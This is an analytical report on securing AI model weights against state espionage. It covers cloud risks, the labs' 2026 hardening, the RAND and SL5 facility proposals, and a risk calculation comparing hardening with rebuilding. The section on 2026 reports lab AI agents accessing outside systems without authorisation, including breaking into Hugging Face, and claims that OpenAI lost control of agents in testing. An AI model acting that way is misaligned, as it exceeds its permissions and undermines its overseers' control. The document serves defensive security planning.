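Anthropic said ASL-3 was meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers without state backing. Its policy at the time excluded insiders who could get access to the systems that process weights, state programmes that specifically targeted the company, and about ten other groups with similar resources. If China was behind Aurora, as seems likely, the standard was not designed to stop attackers like the ones who broke into Google.

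### Computers that belong to somebody else

Anthropic's customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of its weights are in those companies' data centres. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this broke Anthropic's own policy. He said the policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but an executive at one of the three companies could send such a team to the machines, and a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would think this worth the risk within a year.

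Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud where it deployed models. A colleague argued that the policy did not cover the attack Habryka described. Another commenter objected that Amazon had designed its servers so that its staff could not access customers' data, and that an independent security firm had found no gaps in the design.

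Much of the argument was about what "insider" means in Anthropic's policy. Amazon's design makes it hard for an employee to read a customer's data with normal tools. Habryka worried that somebody could tamper with the hardware, and he noted that Anthropic's own paper on the subject recommends protections that most data centres don't have. Theft on an executive's orders seems unlikely, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit a technician at the same data centre. The lab's security would then depend on how well another company vets and watches its staff.

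Smaller providers may be a bigger problem. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt tested 25 companies that rent out AI chips for *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026). At some of them, a customer could see information about other customers, read their data, or break out of a container and take over the server. In one case, using two accounts they owned, the testers combined several flaws to run their own code in another customer's environment. The exposed customers included banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. Most of the flaws were simple, and some had been publicly known for more than three years. The providers have since fixed them.

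Nanos and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent from companies of this type. The leading labs protect themselves by renting whole machines without the provider's software on them, insisting on zero-trust rules, and generally giving the provider's staff only read access. Renting a whole machine removes the danger from another customer on the same server. But providers reassign machines from one customer to the next, and these protections help less if somebody has altered the firmware. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarises a study by Lava Labs that ranks compromised firmware and hardware as the most severe risk to AI data centres, partly because it is hard to detect.

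A lab that rents its machines can rebuild by creating a new environment in a few days, but it still has to trust the provider's hardware and management systems. If it suspects those are compromised, it needs a different provider or its own data center.

### What changed in 2026

Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) both describe labs' own AI agents reaching outside systems without authorisation in 2026. An internal network can therefore be unsafe even without a foreign intruder. The labs had to contain programs they were deliberately running as well as keep intruders out, and much of what they announced serves both purposes.

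| Lab and date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Fewer people and programs have permanent access to weights; computing clusters block outbound traffic by default; internal services verify each other's identity | Hardening in place |
| Anthropic, August | High-risk cybersecurity tests run in more strongly isolated sandboxes | Separation of one kind of work |
| OpenAI, August | Fewer shared services and permanent privileges; better security logs | Hardening in place |
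| OpenAI, August | Risky research work moves to new environments, isolated from the internet and from other internal networks | Separate environments |
| Anthropic, October | The company aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027 | Hardening in place |
| Anthropic, October | Prototypes show how key work would run without outside connections; some customer-facing systems are to move to isolated environments | Separate environments, mostly experimental |

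Anthropic had started hardening its networks in April, before the public incidents. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set criteria each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

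The identity checks between services resemble BeyondProd, and the retired configurations resemble the forgotten systems Google found during its move. The post does not describe a search for intruders who might already have been inside.

OpenAI's response was more disruptive. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant amount of work was still on hold until OpenAI moved it to environments that met the new requirements. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that an intruder or agent that took over one program or supporting service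 would have to defeat another safeguard to reach the internet from there.

Google let its employees keep working on the old network until their computers were ready to move, whereas OpenAI stopped the work first and let it resume only under the new rules. Stopping the work first is safer, and OpenAI's decision to do so shows that a lab will accept a disruptive pause when the danger is obvious, although the danger from spies rarely is.

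OpenAI's requirements concern how well it has isolated a piece of work, so code that somebody had altered before the move could still pass.

#### Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks

Anthropic publishes its security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and updates to the roadmap show the company weighing hardening against separation. Besides general hardening, it had planned two "moonshot" projects, including a mock research environment under extreme security. In May 2026 it postponed both moonshots to concentrate on hardening, which it expected to improve safety more. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the one or two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

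By 19 October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main work under such conditions. It had also examined which systems would take longest to change if it wanted an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any other. It spent most of the effort running real tasks in prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity. Anthropic has not published that figure, and it largely left out physical security.

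The company plans to put some inference systems, which run finished models for users, into isolated environments soon. Inference is probably an easier place to start than research because its software changes less often and the system mainly takes in text and sends text back. Researchers constantly need new software, outside data and each other's results, all of which a guard at the boundary would have to check.

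For the other moonshot, which deals with tampering, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The signatures have already revealed one rare and harmless fault. A similar check could help a lab moving to a new environment confirm that it is running the weights it meant to transfer.

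### Whether the measures are good enough

The critics' best-known judgements are now rather old. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were between levels 2 and 3 on the five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Level 3 is roughly what a company needs to stop a capable criminal group such as Lapsus$, and level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner compared the labs' security to that of a random start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic have since addressed some of these complaints, such as the lack of basic internal controls. Harris and Harris acknowledged in 2025 that security had improved somewhat, but their sources still considered it "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks".

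OpenAI and Anthropic say that their security is serious and improving, and their published documents support this. But neither claims in those documents that it can keep out a leading intelligence service that has made breaking in a priority. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. So the dispute is mostly about how soon the labs need that level of protection and what they should give up for it.

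Critics doubt that the labs will pay for it voluntarily. Ladish guessed that full protection might take a third of an AI company's budget, putting it at a disadvantage to companies that didn't pay. Aschenbrenner argued that labs that slowed down for security would also fall behind, and thought that only government help could make them secure against China. Some of this looks too pessimistic after 2026, when both labs slowed their own work for security. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of AI agents alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But both companies acted after seeing a specific danger, and neither has accepted air-gapped research, which would be much more inconvenient.

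Even Harris and Harris warn that burdensome security could make American labs lose their lead as surely as theft could. A commenter on Habryka's post suggested that weak security might be useful, because companies would hesitate to spend $100 billion on a model that rivals could steal. But weak security would also let criminals and hostile states get the model, which seems a serious harm to accept in order to slow a race.

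The 2026 incidents gave critics newer evidence about detection. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incident, which happened in April, and began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reported in November that the state was suing OpenAI over claims, not yet tested in court, that the company had lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing and had missed warnings.

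Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it disclosed in July, because the models were running in another company's test environment that somebody had mistakenly left open to the internet. That distinction is fair, but Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and had usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It took months to notice, even though an agent in a test leaves a complete transcript of what it did, which is much more than a careful human spy would leave.

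Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, which would make the systems' weights far more valuable to a foreign state. Its main hardening programme is not due to finish until July of that year.

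## Proposals for purpose-built facilities to hold AI models

Most of the labs' security work in 2026 improved networks that were already in use. RAND researchers, the SL5 Task Force and the consultancy Gladstone AI have proposed putting the most valuable models in buildings designed to protect them. These buildings would be closer to a fresh environment than anything Google has described. But the proposals deal mainly with preventing future thefts, and less with how a lab would leave a network that intruders may already control.

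### RAND's five security levels

RAND introduced its scale in the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale defines each level by the attackers a lab should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state intelligence services, in their ordinary operations |
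| 5 | The most capable of those services, in their top-priority operations |

If a Chinese agency ran Aurora, the attack on Google probably belonged at level 4, since the intruders pursued a few dozen companies at once with a fairly standard back door. Level 5, or SL5, is much more demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They spend years on the operation, have up to $1 billion, and can use access that their state has developed over decades. SL5 security is meant only to "plausibly" stop them.

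RAND identified 38 ways to attack a lab, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo lists them by category in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Some are familiar from Aurora, such as deceiving employees, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software. Others include bribing or blackmailing staff, getting an agent hired, altering equipment before delivery, picking up computers' faint radio signals, and breaking in with weapons. BeyondCorp deals with only a few of these, so a lab seeking SL5 also has to consider its building, staff and suppliers.

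Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, says RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for levels 4 and 5 where it is available. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of a chip, so other software on the same machine cannot read it.

Nevo, who also worked on the 2024 report, wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a determined attack by a leading state.

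### RAND's data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, is the narrowest of the proposals. It covers running finished models but not training them. RAND would divide each data centre into strictly separated partitions and connect them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so an intruder at the receiving end can't send anything back through it.

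In a simplified version of such a facility, a query from an emergency planner might travel like this:

1. She types a question about evacuation routes at a terminal outside the protected area. A computer there reduces it to plain text of limited length, adds a request number and discards everything else.
2. The text passes through a diode into an inner partition, which checks its format again.
3. The machines that hold the model's weights run the model on the text and produce an answer. They have no browser, email or other software that the task does not need.
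4. A separate checker confirms that the answer is plain text, is short enough and belongs to a numbered request. The answer then leaves through a second diode that points outwards.
5. The outer computer matches the number to the planner's request and displays the answer.

An intruder who has taken over the outer computer can read the planner's questions and send malicious text inwards, but cannot log in to the machines that hold the weights or browse their files. The intruder can see only what comes out of the second diode. That outward route is the weak point, because a compromised machine inside could hide small pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The checker therefore has to limit how much text leaves, as well as what kind.

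RAND wants designers to formally verify the protocols between partitions. They would write each protocol as a set of mathematical rules and prove that no sequence of messages can break a stated requirement, such as that nothing leaves except answers to numbered requests. Ordinary testing tries only some of the possible sequences, while a proof covers all of them. But the proof applies only to what the designers described mathematically. If they left out the radio signals a server emits, it doesn't show that the system is safe from an attacker who listens to them.

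Proofs of this kind are practical only for small systems, so RAND recommends minimal, purpose-built functions, with critical components designed down to their circuits. Google's BeyondCorp takes nearly the opposite approach, with a large central system that makes complicated decisions and can change its rules across the company within half an hour. RAND's facility would have fewer flaws to patch because it would have fewer functions, but its fixed software would be slow to change when someone found a flaw.

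RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers and releases a new model every few months would find it very hard to operate under these restrictions. Researchers would be affected much less because their experiments would continue outside the facilities, but their code, training methods and unfinished models would also remain outside.

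RAND is the most optimistic of the three groups about timing. It says operators can build such facilities today with proven technologies, and it wants them to start detailed design and prototyping.

### The SL5 Task Force's zones and enclaves

Labs also need to protect models while training and studying them. The SL5 Task Force, part of the Institute for Security and Technology, is preparing a standard that covers this work. It published a first draft, version 0.1, in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June. The updated draft had 43 controls, most of them taken from NIST's general catalogue, with guidance the task force added for AI labs. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Eric Grosse, who formerly led security and privacy engineering at Google. According to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

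Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a lab to get more value from using its models for internal research than from serving customers, so it could afford to keep its best model off the internet.

They propose three layers of protection:

- **Red Zones** are the rooms and buildings that contain the protected computers and every place where staff can use them. They follow US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and normally have no windows. All equipment is wired, and nobody may bring in a phone or use a camera or microphone for calls.
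- The **SL5 Network** operates inside these zones and has no connection to outside networks. It can join a data centre to an office in another city, provided that the traffic passes through at least two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers. A flaw in one device should then not expose the traffic.
- **Weight Enclaves** are smaller, isolated networks within the SL5 Network. They contain the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, including those for training and for studying a model's internal workings. Each enclave stays in one building.

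Racks inside an enclave also need shielding that cuts the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues are still considering whether a lower figure would be enough.

The enclave runs only programs that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers may not write and run code interactively there, although many normally work this way. They have more freedom in the wider SL5 Network, where AI systems can run experimental code without a full human review as long as the code stays in confined environments with few privileges.

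#### A limit on what can leave

Thiergart and colleagues propose hardware that limits how quickly data can leave an enclave, because a thief might go undetected. Their draft lets each lab set the limit. A lab that wants the theft of a two-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) to take at least a year (about 31.5 million seconds) would have to limit outbound traffic to about 500 kilobits per second.

That limit still lets out roughly 10,000 words of plain text every second, far more than a research team can read. It is more restrictive for the automated research Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, because 200 AI agents would use the entire allowance if each produced 50 words a second for use outside the enclave. A thief could also shorten the theft to three months by rounding the weights from two bytes to half a byte each, which would usually make the model slightly worse.

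Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay within the limit. The lab can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them out, or move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The most capable model can also send out a short plan for an experiment and leave the work to less capable models outside.

The limit is a bigger problem for labs that train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Data above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying updates between sites once a day and admit that such training may be infeasible.

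### Assuming that the host machine is compromised

An AI chip, or accelerator, usually sits in a server with an ordinary processor and operating system, called the host. The host loads programs onto the accelerator and moves data in and out of its memory. In most systems, an intruder with full control of the host can therefore read a model's weights as they pass through it. Bellovin's example of the altered Linux kernel shows how well such an intruder can hide.

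Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators that can protect the weights even from their own host. The weights reach the host encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its memory, then decrypts the weights there and runs the computation. It encrypts anything confidential again before it lets the host back into that memory. The accelerator also encrypts its traffic to neighbouring accelerators, so anyone tapping a cable would get only encrypted data.

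The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator. The accelerator uses the key to sign a record of the software it started with, and the system that supplies the weights checks this record before sending them. Google's Titan chip similarly uses measurements at start-up, but it protects the whole server, whereas the draft treats the server as potentially hostile.

This assumption is useful to a lab that fears it has brought an intruder into the enclave. Malware on a host there would not automatically reach the weights, even if it went undetected. It could still stop the accelerator from working or send false information to other parts of the system.

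Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. Commercial chipmakers also generally don't promise protection from someone with physical access. Thiergart and colleagues describe how a compromised host could also leak the weights by combining several permitted operations in a certain order. Researchers have demonstrated one possible remedy on another type of chip, whose built-in software checks the order of operations. A lab could also combine many small operations into one larger program and verify that the program leaks nothing.

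Chip companies have to include such features before they finalise a design for manufacture, which happens years before a lab receives the product. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question, and that availability may well determine when anyone can meet the standard.

### Gladstone AI's call for a new data centre

In Gladstone AI's 2025 report, Harris and Harris argued for a new data centre with security designed in from the start. The report was about an American project to develop superintelligence, so the facility would have to train models as well as run them. Their two main arguments concerned components from China and weaknesses in existing data centres and labs.

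Perrigo reported that Harris and Harris wrote that China makes most of the generators, transformers and other critical components that data centres need. They expected China to delay replacement parts after an attack disabled a data centre, especially if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. They also predicted that delivery times would "start to lengthen mysteriously" as China diverted components to its own facilities.

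Dependence on Chinese parts is easy to believe, and an operator could check it from purchase records. The prediction about deliberate delays is weaker, because delivery times can also lengthen when everybody orders at once. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that construction is proceeding at an unprecedented rate and that American operators' spending on physical assets rose 40 percent between 2022 and 2024. A late transformer would therefore be poor evidence of a secret Chinese policy, unless Chinese buyers were receiving theirs on time.

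The argument is also partly a case against a new building, which needs its own transformers and generators before it can open. An existing data centre already has them and needs only spares. Building anew would help only if the owner bought from other countries or kept a large stock of parts. Nevo suggests domestic production and strategic reserves of critical AI components, similar to the US petroleum reserve. Those measures would help existing data centres too.

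Tampering with equipment is a separate risk from delays in delivering it. A sabotaged transformer can shut down a site but is unlikely to expose a model's weights, while a device hidden in a server might do both. A new facility is safer from tampering than an old one only if its owner can inspect the servers or buy them from suppliers it has better reason to trust.

The second argument has more support. Some of Harris and Harris's most serious claims, including the one about the attack on a top technology company's data centre, come from unnamed people, but others have publicly reached much the same conclusion about current defences. IAPS says that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, and the Institute for Security and Technology says the labs' best current practices fall short of SL5. These are expert judgements and do not show that a state has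 stolen a model.

Some of the weaknesses that Harris and Harris reported would remain after a move to a new building. A former OpenAI researcher said his company had left known flaws unfixed for months, and a lab that does this on its old network may do the same on its new one.

### What would come from the old network

None of the three proposals is a plan for moving out of a compromised lab, but each facility would have to take in something from outside, which could bring the compromise with it. That risk is easiest to control in RAND's facility because so little goes in.

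#### Code and data

RAND's facility would need only a small amount of new software, which its designers could check closely. A training site needs far more. Nevo notes that the leading AI labs can have up to billions of lines of code, and he wants US government agencies such as DARPA to develop tools for auditing it, rewriting insecure parts and replacing unsafe dependencies. This suggests that he did not think labs could buy the tools.

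Under the task force's draft, outside data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools look for attacks in text, images, code and any other data a model might take in, and people review at least a sample of what the tools flag. The lab records which version of a tool checked which data, so it can check old imports again when the tools improve. This would be useful for material from a suspect network, since a back door that nobody recognises in 2026 may be recognisable in 2028.

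Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best detection now available is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The lab's signature on a program proves that the lab approved it, but the people who tested it may have missed an old back door.

#### Weights

RAND's facility does not train models, so it has to import weights from elsewhere. It can protect those weights from later theft but can't recover a copy that somebody has already taken. Nevo explicitly proposes importing models after training, with small inference sites serving as "emergency" homes for those that turn out to be critical.

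A lab can compare checksums to confirm that the weights did not change during the move, but the checksums will still match if intruders altered the training data earlier. The draft lists training data, prompts and configuration files as material to screen, but not weights. Retraining the model from checked data inside the new facility would be safer, but it would take months and an enormous amount of computing, and RAND's design could not support it.

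The lab must also delete the copies it leaves behind. Nevo lists additional, less secure copies as one way to bypass a security system. If the lab still serves the same model to customers from ordinary data centres, a thief can steal it from there. The facilities are therefore most useful for a model that a lab has not yet released.

#### Staff

The task force's draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Every employee fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People at the two highest levels are also interviewed, as are their references. The lab repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government, and doubt that private vetting is enough.

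The other rules might have made Linwei Ding's thefts from Google harder. He could not have uploaded documents to a personal cloud account from a network without an internet connection. Red Zone entrances require more than a badge, so a colleague could not have recorded him as present with his badge alone. Rules on second jobs and foreign contacts would have covered his start-up in China, though he might not have disclosed it.

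A trusted employee can still leave with knowledge of training methods. A separate RAND report defines five security levels for protecting such knowledge.

#### Chips

A lab that moves to a new building would probably buy new accelerators, but it could not see what happened to them in the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want manufacturers to protect chips from tampering at every stage, and labs to X-ray critical components and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery.

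Testing a sample of chips is a good way to find a fault that every chip shares, but it may miss a few altered ones. If attackers had altered 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one, and the test would still have to detect the alteration.

### The cost of building and the cost of waiting

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the US government to own them and companies to help run them, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Like Ladish and Aschenbrenner, he doubts that companies would pay for such security voluntarily. He cites competitive pressure and notes that a company would not bear all the harm from an intrusion. If a foreign state planted a back door for use in a future war, for example, the company's peacetime profits would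 be unaffected.

Delay would add to the cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) used a financial model to estimate that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If losses scale with capacity, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion, and a five-megawatt pilot of RAND's design perhaps $25 million. The cost of delay is therefore a much weaker objection to a small inference site.

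Supporters mainly reply that labs can prepare now and decide later. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its earlier web page gives a range of three to six months. Nevo likewise calls for a two-to-three-year programme to develop tools that labs would not have to use immediately. He thinks this would not in itself slow AI research.

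Starting early probably reduces the total cost. IAPS argues that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post, similarly argues that if a lab waits until security is critical, its engineers will have to use whatever the security team can put together in a hurry.

But a lab can't start using a shielded building within six months unless somebody has already built it, ordered suitable chips and vetted enough staff. The lab would have to pay for most of this before knowing whether the building was needed. Even if it planned to open a facility in 2028, a lab that suspects intruders in 2026 would have to protect its existing network in the meantime.

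A new building may not always be necessary. Nevo wants a feasibility study to consider whether existing government and commercial sites could be converted. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues for adding defences to a data centre whose servers may contain hidden devices, and would tolerate a very small leak to make the work cheaper and faster. At five kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each would take more than three years. Like Anthropic's limit on outbound data, this approach would protect weights but not training methods.

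### Untested systems and impatient researchers

A new facility could have serious faults that nobody has had time to find. To address this, RAND proposes using proven technologies, keeping the functions few and verifying the critical parts mathematically. This is convincing for a diode, which does one simple thing, but less so for the whole facility, because the combination of parts is new and designers can combine reliable parts badly.

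Nevo proposes starting with small inference sites, where engineers can test individual components and train staff before anyone builds a large-scale training site. He also wants government teams to attack important AI systems every three months, using previously unknown software flaws, deception, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. These exercises would test whether the parts work together, which a proof about one protocol can't establish.

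Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether encrypted links between cities can withstand attack by a leading state, or whether anybody can build a reliable detector for malicious data. In the draft, a lab's own security chief certifies its buildings, so a company under pressure to release a model would be inspecting itself. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this provides meaningful assurance.

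Strict rules may also encourage researchers to work around them. If a small change to an experiment takes days of testing and signing, a researcher may move the work to an older model outside the enclave or keep an extra copy of something she should have deleted. Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce this temptation by making the enclave small and allowing quick experiments in the rest of the SL5 Network. This should help people who only need a model's answers, but it does much less for those who train models or study their internal workings, because they need the weights.

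The rules for Red Zones could slow down everybody else. Every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be in one, but only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Keeping two people in a zone around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees. A lab with hundreds of researchers would have to clear most of them to the highest level, which the draft associates with custodians of the weights, or pay for many escorts. Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine the draft considerably, and they will probably have to change these rules.

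### What exists in late 2026

No lab appears to have announced a completed SL5 facility, although a government could have built one in secret. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the task force's leader said that labs were not on track to have even the option of SL5, and hoped to change that within three years. About halfway through that period, the task force has an early draft standard. In August 2026, RAND was still asking others to start detailed designs and prototypes.

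Other organisations are still working out which rules should apply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines where common security standards do not suit facilities that train advanced models. In July 2026 NIST published the first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a study of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. Anthropic's prototypes of isolated work may be the closest thing to a practical trial at a leading lab.

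## Hardening and rebuilding compared

No AI lab appears to have announced a move to a new environment to escape a suspected spy, and the closest cases differ in important ways.

| Case | New | Reused | Time taken | How anyone could tell that the intruder was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's BeyondCorp | Office network, device certificates, combined inventory, access rules | Staff, laptops, most applications, existing records of users and devices | About seven years, to "mostly complete" in early 2018 | Google has published no test |
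| Maersk after NotPetya | Windows installations on PCs and servers | The directory copy from Lagos, mainframes, Linux machines, backups | Nine days for the directory, four weeks for all laptops, three months for the whole business | The malware had visibly destroyed machines, and the rebuilt ones kept working |
| Microsoft since 2023 | Protected storage for signing keys, stronger logins | Its cloud and the applications running on it | 32 months by July 2026, and unfinished | Microsoft's figures count controls, not intruders |
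| AI labs today | Isolated environments for some risky work, tighter control of weights | Staff, most code, sign-on systems, rented computers | Months for single measures; Anthropic's main programme runs to July 2027 | The labs have published no test |
| Proposed facilities | Buildings, networks, chips | Staff, and either finished weights or the code and data to train them | The SL5 Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029 | Nobody could be certain, but the task force's cap on outgoing data would limit what a surviving intruder took |

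Only Maersk has a good answer in the last column, and a spy would not have left it the same evidence. Maersk may also have reused more hardware than its chairman implied. ITPro quotes him on installing "new" servers and PCs, while SecurityWeek describes the same work as reinstalling software on nearly 50,000 devices. SecurityWeek's description better fits the technology chief's account of putting a new Windows build on damaged machines. Reusing machines made little difference against NotPetya, but malware in a computer's firmware would have survived the reinstallation.

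The times range from days to years, largely because the owners accepted different amounts of disruption. According to CIO Dive, Maersk worked essentially without IT during the rebuild, and its volume fell by 20 percent. A lab whose systems still work is unlikely to accept that much disruption on suspicion alone, so its rebuild would probably take much longer than Maersk's.

These cases don't show which option is safer for a lab. A rough calculation can at least show what the answer depends on.

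### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a lab has valuable weights on its network and suspects an intruder but can't confirm it. The lab wants to know the chance of losing the weights over the next 36 months. The calculation needs four inputs, all of them illustrations and not estimates for any real lab:

- *p* = 0.3 is the chance that an intruder is already inside.
- *e* = 0.5 is the chance that hardening evicts him.
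- *c* = 0.2 is the chance of carry-over, so that he gets into the fresh environment along with the lab's code, data or staff.
- *h* = 0.05 is the chance, in each month he is still inside, that he steals the weights.

The lab finishes hardening at month 6. The fresh environment opens at month 18, when the lab moves the weights into it and deletes the old copies. If the intruder fails in a given month with probability *r* = 1 − *h* = 0.95, he fails for *n* months in a row with probability *r*ⁿ.

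| Plan | Chance of theft within 36 months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | *p* × (1 − *r*³⁶) | 25% |
| Hardening alone | *p* × [1 − *r*⁶ × (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *r*³⁰)] | 17% |
| Fresh environment alone | *p* × [1 − *r*¹⁸ × (1 − *c* + *c* × *r*¹⁸)] | 20% |
| Both | *p* × [1 − *r*⁶ × (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *r*¹² × (1 − *c* + *c* × *r*¹⁸))] | 14% |

With hardening alone, an intruder fails to steal the weights in the first six months with probability 0.95⁶, or 0.735. The lab then has an even chance of evicting him. If it doesn't, he fails for another 30 months with probability 0.95³⁰, or 0.215. An intruder therefore fails overall with probability 0.735 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.215) = 0.446, and succeeds with probability 0.554. The chance that there is an intruder is 0.3, so the overall risk of theft is 16.6 percent.

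If the lab only builds the fresh environment, the intruder has 18 months on the old network and fails throughout with probability 0.397. He can try again after the move only if he was carried over, which has probability 0.2. The weights therefore stay safe with probability 0.397 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.397) = 0.349, and the overall risk is 19.5 percent. If the lab both hardens its network and builds the fresh environment, the weights stay safe with probability 0.542 and the risk is 13.7 percent.

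The fresh environment does worse than hardening because it opens late. Of its 19.5 points of risk, 18.1 come from the months before it opens. Even a perfect fresh environment, with no carry-over, would leave the lab worse off than hardening alone if it took 18 months to build. With the other inputs unchanged, rebuilding alone has less risk than hardening alone only if the fresh environment opens in under 12.8 months.

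The value of *p* does not affect this comparison because it multiplies every line of the table equally. A lab that becomes twice as suspicious should probably spend more on security, but greater suspicion alone is not a reason to prefer rebuilding to hardening.

The value of *e* matters much more. If hardening has less than about a one-in-three chance of evicting the intruder, the fresh environment is the better choice even at month 18. Against a state's spies, a one-in-two chance may be optimistic. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the median intrusion investigated by the security firm Mandiant in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median for long-term espionage was 122 days. These figures leave out spies whom nobody has found, so the true figure for espionage is probably higher.

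Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) also reports that sophisticated espionage groups hid in "unmonitored edge devices", such as VPN gateways, which sit where a network meets the internet. Mandiant notes that these devices typically lack the standard monitoring that other computers have. A lab could reinstall every laptop and still leave intruders a foothold on an edge device. Replacing these devices, or finding a way to monitor them, may therefore raise *e* more than further work on laptops that the lab already watches closely.

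The faster an intruder is likely to steal the weights, the sooner a rebuild has to finish. To beat hardening, the new environment has to open within about eight months if *h* is 20 percent a month, and within about 16 months if *h* is 1 percent. The Aurora intruders' raid on Gaia took less than two days, so an intruder who can already reach the weights may steal them soon. A low *h* is more plausible for an intruder who has reached only the sales department's systems and is still looking for a way to the weights.

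### If the weights do not exist yet

In a variant with one changed assumption, the lab has nothing worth stealing today but will finish training a much more capable model at month 18. If it has built a fresh environment, it trains the model there. The intruder can steal the weights only during the last 18 months, and if he is present for that whole period, his probability of success is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 0.603.

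| Plan | Chance that an intruder can reach the new weights | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 18% |
| Hardening alone | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 9% |
| Fresh environment alone | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 4% |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03 | 2% |

The fresh environment now does better than hardening because the weights do not appear until month 18, so an intruder in the old network cannot steal them while the lab builds. After that, the outcome depends on whether the intruder is in the environment that holds the weights. With these inputs, an intruder is less likely to carry over into the fresh environment than to survive the clean-up of the old one. The speed of hardening also stops mattering, provided that the lab finishes before month 18.

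This result requires the lab to train the model inside the new environment. The Weight Enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose meet this condition, but RAND's proposed data centres don't, because they take only finished models. Buildings and chips have long lead times, so a lab can't wait until a few months before it needs such an enclave to decide on one.

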